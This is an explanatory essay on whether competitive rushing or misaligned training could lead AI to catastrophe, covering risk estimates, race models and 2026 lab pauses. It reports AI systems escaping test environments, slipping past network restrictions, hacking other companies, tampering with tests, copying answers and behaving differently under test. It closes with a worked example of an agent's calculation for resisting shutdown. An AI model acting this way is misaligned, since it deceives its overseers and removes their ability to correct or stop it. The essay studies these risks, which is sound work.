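# Could rushed or misaligned AI cause a catastrophe? The arguments and the risk estimates compared

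## The claim, and what "catastrophe" means in it

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it could cause a catastrophe. They say competing companies will deploy very capable systems before anyone can make those systems reliably pursue the intended goals. In the gravest version of the argument, everyone dies. Researchers have made versions of the argument for years, with probabilities ranging from a small fraction of one per cent to far above ten per cent. In September 2026, the argument reached a mass audience within days.

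On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. He wrote on X that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

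According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low, as Anthropic had judged in its latest risk report. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. A reader who hears only the 10% figure will look for the danger in current chatbots, find little, and may dismiss the number. The dispute is largely about whether future systems will be dangerous and how soon they will exist.

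### The reaction

Several respected people in the field backed the warning. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior people at the AI companies tend to be more concerned. He said researchers only have methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the technology, told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* also reports dissenting views. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans, and Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the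 US Defense Department, called the whole thing a "doom loop". In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

Other critics saw a promotional motive, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treated Hubinger's words as a threat. Coxon at least had little to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though that doesn't show whether he is right. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

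The size of a warning's audience also doesn't show whether the warning is true. Coxon's post passed 150 million views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mostly to timing, because American opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime. He says earlier warnings met a weaker political response, including an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence, which can spread a true warning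 as easily as a false one.

The belief was already common before Coxon wrote. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that ended on 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Another poll, which Common Dreams reported the day after the resignation, found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported a bill against superintelligent programs.

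### The argument in five premises

A post on X leaves most of the reasoning out. Written in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers compete in a race, in which each gains by moving faster and loses by waiting.
2. Under that pressure they deploy systems before they can verify that the systems are aligned. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether inside the company that built it or outside.
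3. Some of the capable systems are misaligned, which is to say that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.
4. These systems have the ability and the access to do harm on a vast scale.
5. Nobody corrects them in time.

Catastrophe follows if all five premises hold. If any of them fails, this route no longer leads to catastrophe, though others may. The public dispute is easier to follow when each remark is matched to the premise it bears on. Coxon's main testimony is about the race. He wrote that staff at Anthropic believe that no rival will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. He offered less evidence about premature deployment. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

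Marks's remark about "nudging" supports the premise about misalignment, and events of the summer partly support it too. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Those incidents are good evidence that a capable model can do serious things nobody asked it to do, but weaker evidence that any model has lasting aims of its own.

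Marcus objects to the fourth premise, at least where the harm is extinction. Michael objects to the fifth, because he expects the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government to contain the damage. The fourth premise also looks false for the systems of early 2026, because the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hubinger's assessment of "low" for present models is consistent with that judgement.

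The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* assumes much less than the five premises do. Its "ultra-minimal" argument doesn't depend on a race or on misaligned aims. It assumes that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. It concludes only that caution and research are worthwhile. To rebut it, an opponent has to show that catastrophe is improbable enough to ignore, which is much harder than showing that it is improbable. The five premises are also meant to explain how the catastrophe would happen, so they give critics more to dispute.

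### Haste without misalignment, and misalignment without haste

People often speak of "rushed" and "misaligned" AI in one breath, but either can do great damage without the other.

A rushed AI system could cause a catastrophe without having the wrong aims. A power company might hurry an AI controller into service to keep up with competitors, and the controller might black out half a continent in January by doing exactly what its operators asked on the basis of faulty sensor readings. A developer might rush out a model that helps any user, including one who asks for a pathogen. This kind of misuse depends on the system being obedient. Forecasters take such cases seriously. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) what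 might cause a major AI-driven harm event. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower.

Even a developer with no rivals and ten years for testing could release a misaligned system. Its tests might not distinguish a system that shares the developer's aims from one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. This worry has some basis, since Coxon described models that know they are being tested as "just a daily fact" of the work. Extra time helps if somebody uses it to find a method that works, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find one in that time.

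The distinction affects both how to read the evidence and which remedies would help. A high forecast for infrastructure failures supports the claim that hasty deployment is dangerous, but it is almost no evidence for the premise about misaligned aims. An agreement to slow down would ease the pressure to race, but someone would still have to solve alignment during the pause. Neither slowing down nor solving alignment would stop a terrorist with an obedient model.

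### A ladder of outcomes

In what follows "catastrophe" means very large-scale harm, and the threshold has to accompany every figure, because researchers set it at wildly different heights.

The lowest threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at MIT, uses "catastrophic" only for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000, but the damage thresholds are the same, so a software failure that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would meet both definitions.

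The MIT experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual, meaning no AI-specific safety measures beyond those now in place. Hubinger's figure is also "more than 10%", but the two estimates have almost nothing else in common. A severity scale from MIT FutureTech can obscure the difference because its top level includes both "more than one million deaths" and "existential threat to humanity". Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the minimum for that level.

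A more severe catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, upwards of 800 million people. Disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, ranks above that even if no one dies, because it is permanent, whereas the survivors of a terrible plague can rebuild and choose again. Extinction ranks highest. The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so disempowerment will usually count as one.

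Speakers move between these levels, sometimes within a sentence. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans, while Marks, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, wrote more broadly of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguished more carefully between loss of control and death. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people "could die" in that event. The popular shorthand "p(doom)", for the probability of an AI doomsday, hides these differences, because some people use it to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

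An invented engineer, Maria, might hold the following views about what AI will cause by the end of 2050:

| Outcome | Maria's probability | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 65% | One failed power grid would be enough |
| More than one million deaths | 8% | It would take a war or an engineered disease |
| More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | 2% | Most wars and epidemics stop far short of this |
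| Disempowerment | 4% | People could hand over control bit by bit, and live |
| Extinction | 0.5% | Somebody, somewhere, usually survives |

Maria's estimates are consistent. Any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least a million people, so her figure for the larger event cannot exceed her figure for the smaller. Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so its 4% can be higher than the 2%. A journalist who asked Maria for the chance of "an AI catastrophe" could truthfully print either 65% or 0.5%.

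### How to read a probability of catastrophe

Maria's numbers and Hubinger's number are credences, or probabilities that express a person's degree of belief. They can't be measured frequencies, like an insurer's figure for house fires, because the event has never happened. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, concludes that researchers should warn people without giving numbers. He argues that the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, yet no field has a record of predicting extinctions, whereas epidemiologists facing COVID had earlier outbreaks to study. He is right that no such record supports the number, but warnings without numbers are vague. "A serious risk" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in three, so a listener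 can't compare two such warnings or notice when the speaker changes his mind.

Small probabilities can also matter a great deal when the stakes are large. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or one thousandth of a world population of more than eight billion.

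A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens first. Hubinger's worry has this structure. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, then

P(extinction) ≈ P(superintelligence) × P(extinction, given superintelligence).

Suppose two people agree that superintelligence, if it arrives, has a 20% chance of killing everyone. One thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, which puts the overall risk for that period at 10%. The other gives its arrival only a 5% chance, so their overall estimate is 1%. The estimates differ tenfold only because the two people disagree about timing.

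The time horizon, the period that a probability covers, matters as much. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly 2030, and Hubinger about the next decade, which runs to 2036. A steady risk that adds up to 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and would reach 65% over a century. Risk from AI is unlikely to be steady, since it depends on what developers build and when, so arithmetic alone can't convert a ten-year figure into a hundred-year one. Forecasts from the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel vary with both the time horizon and the pace of AI progress. Their median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and 125 times higher, at 10%, by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid.

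The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five forecasters answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is a little over 13%. The median keeps one extreme answer from dominating the result, but it doesn't reflect that one forecaster in five thinks disaster more likely than not. Anyone who trusts the five equally and wants to calculate expected losses should therefore use the mean.

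The same gap can arise within one person's beliefs. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and Maria thinks each step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. Each step then averages 50%, so the mean risk is 25%. But the four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the median is 9%, and three of the four are below 10%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the spread around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself, because when several steps must all happen, worlds with very low risk outnumber worlds with very high risk.

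## Why developers might deploy before a system is safe

The first two of the five premises concern the behaviour of companies, and they need explaining, because an executive who believes that a system might kill everyone has a strong reason to wait until it's safe. The best-known explanation of why companies might deploy it anyway is a short piece of game theory.

### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's precautions, because its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster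 with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know exactly how capable the other is, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can still win, but it has to make up the leader's lead by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must fall below s − lead. Winning that way is worth just under s − lead to it. If it stays back, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as

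s − lead ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win. That level is s = lead / e, where e is the enmity, or full safety if the lead is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Now suppose the leader in this second race is more cautious and raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5. The follower can then win with a safety of just under 0.3, which it prefers to the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. It overtakes the leader and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, so the leader's extra caution has made everyone less safe. Executives make the same argument when they say that a more careless rival would take their place.

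Leads vary by chance, so the overall risk is an average over all possible leads. The table gives that average for µ = 1, where the largest possible gap in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
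| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger here. With full information the reason is that the best team's average lead shrinks, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. (There is an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.)

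Ignorance is the safest condition in every column of the table, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to drop precautions than a team that can't see anyone. This result doesn't by itself justify secrecy at AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy gets in the way of trust, and teams that don't trust each other can't agree to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

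The results depend heavily on the assumption that precautions slow a team down a lot compared with how much skill speeds it up. Raising µ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk for two fully informed teams at an enmity of 1 from 67% to 23%. In the model, teams also choose only once and the smallest advantage wins everything, whereas real developers can watch each other, share a market and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) replaces the risk taken by the winner alone with a shared risk that every firm's research increases. If that is closer to the truth, beating a careless rival removes less of the danger, because the rival's research has already added to it.

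The assumption about enmity matters less than it seems to. An enmity of 1 is hard to believe when the disaster is extinction, since few executives would consider a competitor's win as bad as their own death. But even at an enmity of 0.1, two fully informed teams with µ at 1 run an average risk of about 10%, because they are sometimes almost level, and then even a mild preference for winning is enough to make them take risks.

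People do seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier actions, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants' lives were not at risk, so the experiment is better evidence about competitiveness than about how people act when they expect to die.

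Racing can lead developers to build systems they can't handle safely, even if they spend the same share of their budgets on safety as they would without a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a capability frontier (the most capable system it has built) and a safety range (the most capable system it could handle safely). Development is safe while the safety range stays ahead of the frontier. Racing advances the frontier sooner and leaves less time at each level of capability for safety research, including research that AI systems could do themselves.

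### The deployment problem

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, described a dilemma he called the "deployment problem". A developer on the verge of very powerful AI might cause a global catastrophe by rushing, but if it waits, someone less cautious might deploy a dangerous system first. Staying out therefore isn't obviously right, even for a conscientious developer. Building a safe system doesn't solve the problem either, because other people may still be building unsafe ones. He compared the developers to people racing through a minefield, where each hopes to be ahead but anyone who moves too fast can set off a disaster.

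Whether a careful company should join the race depends on how much its joining speeds up everyone else. Suppose it would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival would run 40%. If it stays out, the risk is 40%. If it joins with an even chance of winning, and neither company changes its behavior, the risk is 25%, and joining seems almost a duty. But if the closer contest leads both to cut corners on safety, raising their risks to 30% and 60%, the average risk is 45%, and joining has made matters worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, and any developer can believe it is the careful one.

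When any one of several developers can deploy a system alone, restraint by the others doesn't prevent it, so the least careful developer may decide the outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to this problem.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. In a 2025 interview, he strongly rejected the idea that everyone in AI wants to slow down but feels forced to race, according to a summary by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin. If he is right, some developers race because they want to, and an offer to stop together wouldn't tempt them. The premise that developers will race would still hold, and arguably be stronger, but the usual remedy of a joint agreement to stop would look weaker.

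### Does racing pay?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that the race to build AI differs from an ordinary arms race, such as one to build tanks, because the winner may be unable to control what it has built. In that case the winner loses along with everybody else, so hurrying may be foolish even for a perfectly selfish developer.

An invented example shows how far the argument goes. Two developers, A and B, can each be careful, with a 90% chance of a safe AI, or race, with a 50% chance. A racer always beats a careful rival, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. Enmity is 0.3, so a rival's success is worth 0.7. A's expected payoffs are:

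| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| A races | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A does best by matching B's choice, whether that is to be careful or to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more favorable to caution than the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these numbers, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when enmity exceeds about 0.89. Grace is therefore right that mutual caution can last, but mutual racing can last too, and mere suspicion that the other side is racing can lead both developers to race.

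To win in this example, a developer has to give up much more safety than in the race model, and it usually isn't worth it. In the race model, a team level with its rival can win by giving up a little safety, so the teams become less cautious in small steps. I expect real competition to involve both small sacrifices, such as skipping a week of testing, and large ones, such as abandoning all monitoring.

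Grace's argument is also about what developers would be wise to do, whereas the premise is a prediction of their behavior. A developer who thinks the risk of disaster is 1% won't be persuaded by the argument, even if the true risk is 30%.

Fear for its reputation might keep a company from deploying a system before it is safe. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but outsiders may find out that a developer ignored safety, and then it earns nothing. Suppose that ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed. Against one careful rival, it would take two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, it would earn more by ignoring safety only if the chance of exposure were below 25%. The risk of exposure is a real deterrent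 for a company selling to hospitals and banks, but it works less well for systems that a company uses only internally, where customers can't see what it skipped.

Lawsuits have a similar weakness. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's assets, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

Other critics accept that developers will move fast and think they should, because delay also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million avoidable deaths. That is a serious loss, but by Gowers's arithmetic, a year's delay would make up for it by cutting the risk of extinction by less than 0.1 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether a delay would cut the risk at all. Improve the News' *Anthropic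 urges AI labs to pause frontier development* includes the objection that a pause in research makes things more dangerous, because people need hands-on experience to build defences against misuse. That objection is stronger against a halt to all research than against a slowdown in building more capable models while safety work continues.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees in the AI industry wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted an international effort, with US support, to have the tools for slowing down ready in case the world needs them, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

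The copy of the letter's signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 names on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. One count, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation, so the letter is better evidence of senior people's views than of the whole workforce's.

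The statement is strong testimony for the race premise because Amodei, who could slow Anthropic's training now, signed it and so agreed that competition weighs against slowing. Critics viewed the same fact less favourably. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed their complaints, which included virtue signalling, naivety about China, an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' own favour, and an industry "asking Washington to stop work it could theoretically stop itself". The usual reply, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, attributes to experts, is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, and that only a neutral party can verify that everyone has slowed.

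Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too timid. He wanted it to mention stopping before automated research gets out of control, and he said that no mature field of engineering would accept such mild language about a danger to human life. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording, because many people would not have signed a letter that included the word "stop". Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, said that competition law may forbid rivals to coordinate a slowdown.

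Four days earlier, Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. OpenAI later signed that letter too. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei and the supporters of pacing fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. A pacing scheme has to address both fears, because whoever can halt development everywhere holds a great deal of power.

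Financial pressure also discourages a slowdown. Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

After its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another company, OpenAI did what the signatories had said was so difficult and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. Precautions do slow development,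 much as the race model assumes, but OpenAI took them without waiting for its rivals.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated its new model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first model to get that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Caution led OpenAI to strengthen the model's safeguards and probably affected when it was released, but the company still released it. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

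The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got past OpenAI's network restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and on 25 September it announced that it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal work that let them use tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that its case for the run's safety had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

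The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running throughout, so the pause delayed research but cost the company little immediate revenue. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

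On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This is the year's clearest case of a developer putting caution ahead of competition, since OpenAI had a more capable product and chose not to sell it yet.

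These episodes show that a company can slow down alone, but not that it would do so for long. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and the first lasted only two weeks. A six-month pause while a rival pulled ahead would be a harder test. Altman seems to doubt that OpenAI should attempt that alone, since he talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies. In October, OpenAI called for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

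A more basic reason to accept the premise about premature deployment is that companies already deploy systems without the standard of proof used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Those industries use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from 28 September, says that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration because it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI. Deploying without them may be tolerable for present models, but the premise holds only if companies keep doing so when the systems are far more dangerous.

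### Governments as brakes and as racers

According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency.

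The order shows that a government can override competitive pressure within days and restrain more than one rival. It provides little evidence of how cautious the companies themselves are, since Anthropic had already released the models. Officials also did not require proof of alignment before the models became available again.

The US government is also competing with China. In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported both the agreement and the remark in the week of OpenAI's second pause. Trump's remark is the plainest example from 2026 of competition overriding caution, and his government is the only party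 in the country with the power to slow every American developer at once.

Days later, on 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump at the White House. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. In the stag hunt, each developer needs evidence that the others are being careful, and a good auditor could supply it. To do so, auditors would have to examine training as well as finished products, and tell rivals enough to reassure them. All six companies are American, so even thorough audits would leave them uncertain whether developers in China are being careful.

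## Why training might leave a capable system misaligned

Even a good auditor would mostly check that a developer ran its tests and that the model passed, and a model with the wrong aims might pass too. The third premise is that some capable systems will be misaligned even though nobody wants them to be. It rests on an argument about how developers train models.

Here, a system has an "aim" if it tends to bring about a particular result in many different situations, and finds another way when the usual one fails. A chess program aims to win in this sense, whether or not it is conscious.

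The argument is that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the score only approximates what the developers want. Even when the score is accurate, several different aims can produce the same high-scoring behaviour, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Those aims may lead to very different behaviour in situations that training didn't include. A faulty or ambiguous score is therefore enough to make a system misaligned. On this argument, misalignment could be a catastrophe rather than a nuisance because a capable system, whatever its aim, can often do better with more resources and with nobody able to correct it.

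### What the score rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader, usually another program, scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. After enough repetitions, the model may be very good at the task. The developers choose the tasks and the grader, but they don't write aims into the model, so any aims it has are a by-product of training.

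Researchers call a gap between the score and the intention "reward misspecification", and they call exploiting the gap "reward hacking", or simply cheating. A developer who wants working software might score programs with automated tests. A model can raise that score by writing a program that works, or by writing one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern agents often do the latter or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works.)

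Training reinforces cheating that the grader misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes an OpenAI training run in which an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned a positive reward.

This is the best-supported step in the argument, but developers can repair a grader once they notice the fault. How well they can repair it depends on the task. A program that checks mathematical proofs will rarely give a high score to an incorrect one. Nobody has a comparable checker for advice on a ten-year investment or for research into the safety of the next model, so a persuasive but bad answer may score as well as a good one.

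A model that learns to cheat during training may also start to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began considering harmful goals and cooperating with imagined bad actors, which nobody had trained it to do. Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment is evidence that cheating can lead to other misbehaviour but doesn't show that it usually does.

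### The agent that ran past the coin

An accurate score doesn't guarantee that a system learns the right goal either. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it for collecting the coin. The score measured exactly what they wanted, and the agent learned to play well.

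Either of two aims, "get the coin" or "run to the right", would have produced that behaviour. Both earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour one over the other. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past obstacles well, but it ran to the right-hand end anyway. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill carried over to the new levels but the intended aim did not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) pairs the case with an image classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

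When the researchers randomised the coin's position in only about 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. In a set of 10,000 levels, that would be 200 in which running right might miss the coin. This result is a reason to be cautious about the claim that training gives developers no influence over a system's aims.

But the remedy worked because someone knew that the coin's position mattered. Developers of a general-purpose model would have to guess which unintended aims might fit its training and then build situations that penalise each one. Even that would not correct an agent that aimed at whatever its grader rewards. Such an agent would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it. More varied training would never lower its score, because the reward always follows the grader's verdict, even when that verdict conflicts with another aim. It would behave differently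 from an agent with the intended aim only when the grader was mistaken or absent, or when the agent gained control of the grader.

### Resources and correction

The CoinRun agent could do no harm, but a more capable system might seek power as a means to some other aim. Researchers call this instrumental power-seeking.

Suppose an agent aims to keep a company's sales figures high, and each day of success is worth one point to it. Its managers plan to switch it off today. If it has a 10% chance of preventing that and keeping sales high for another 1,000 days, resisting is worth 100 points on average, compared with zero for complying. Money, computing power and copies of itself on other machines would all raise that chance. This incentive to resist requires neither a survival instinct nor a malicious aim.

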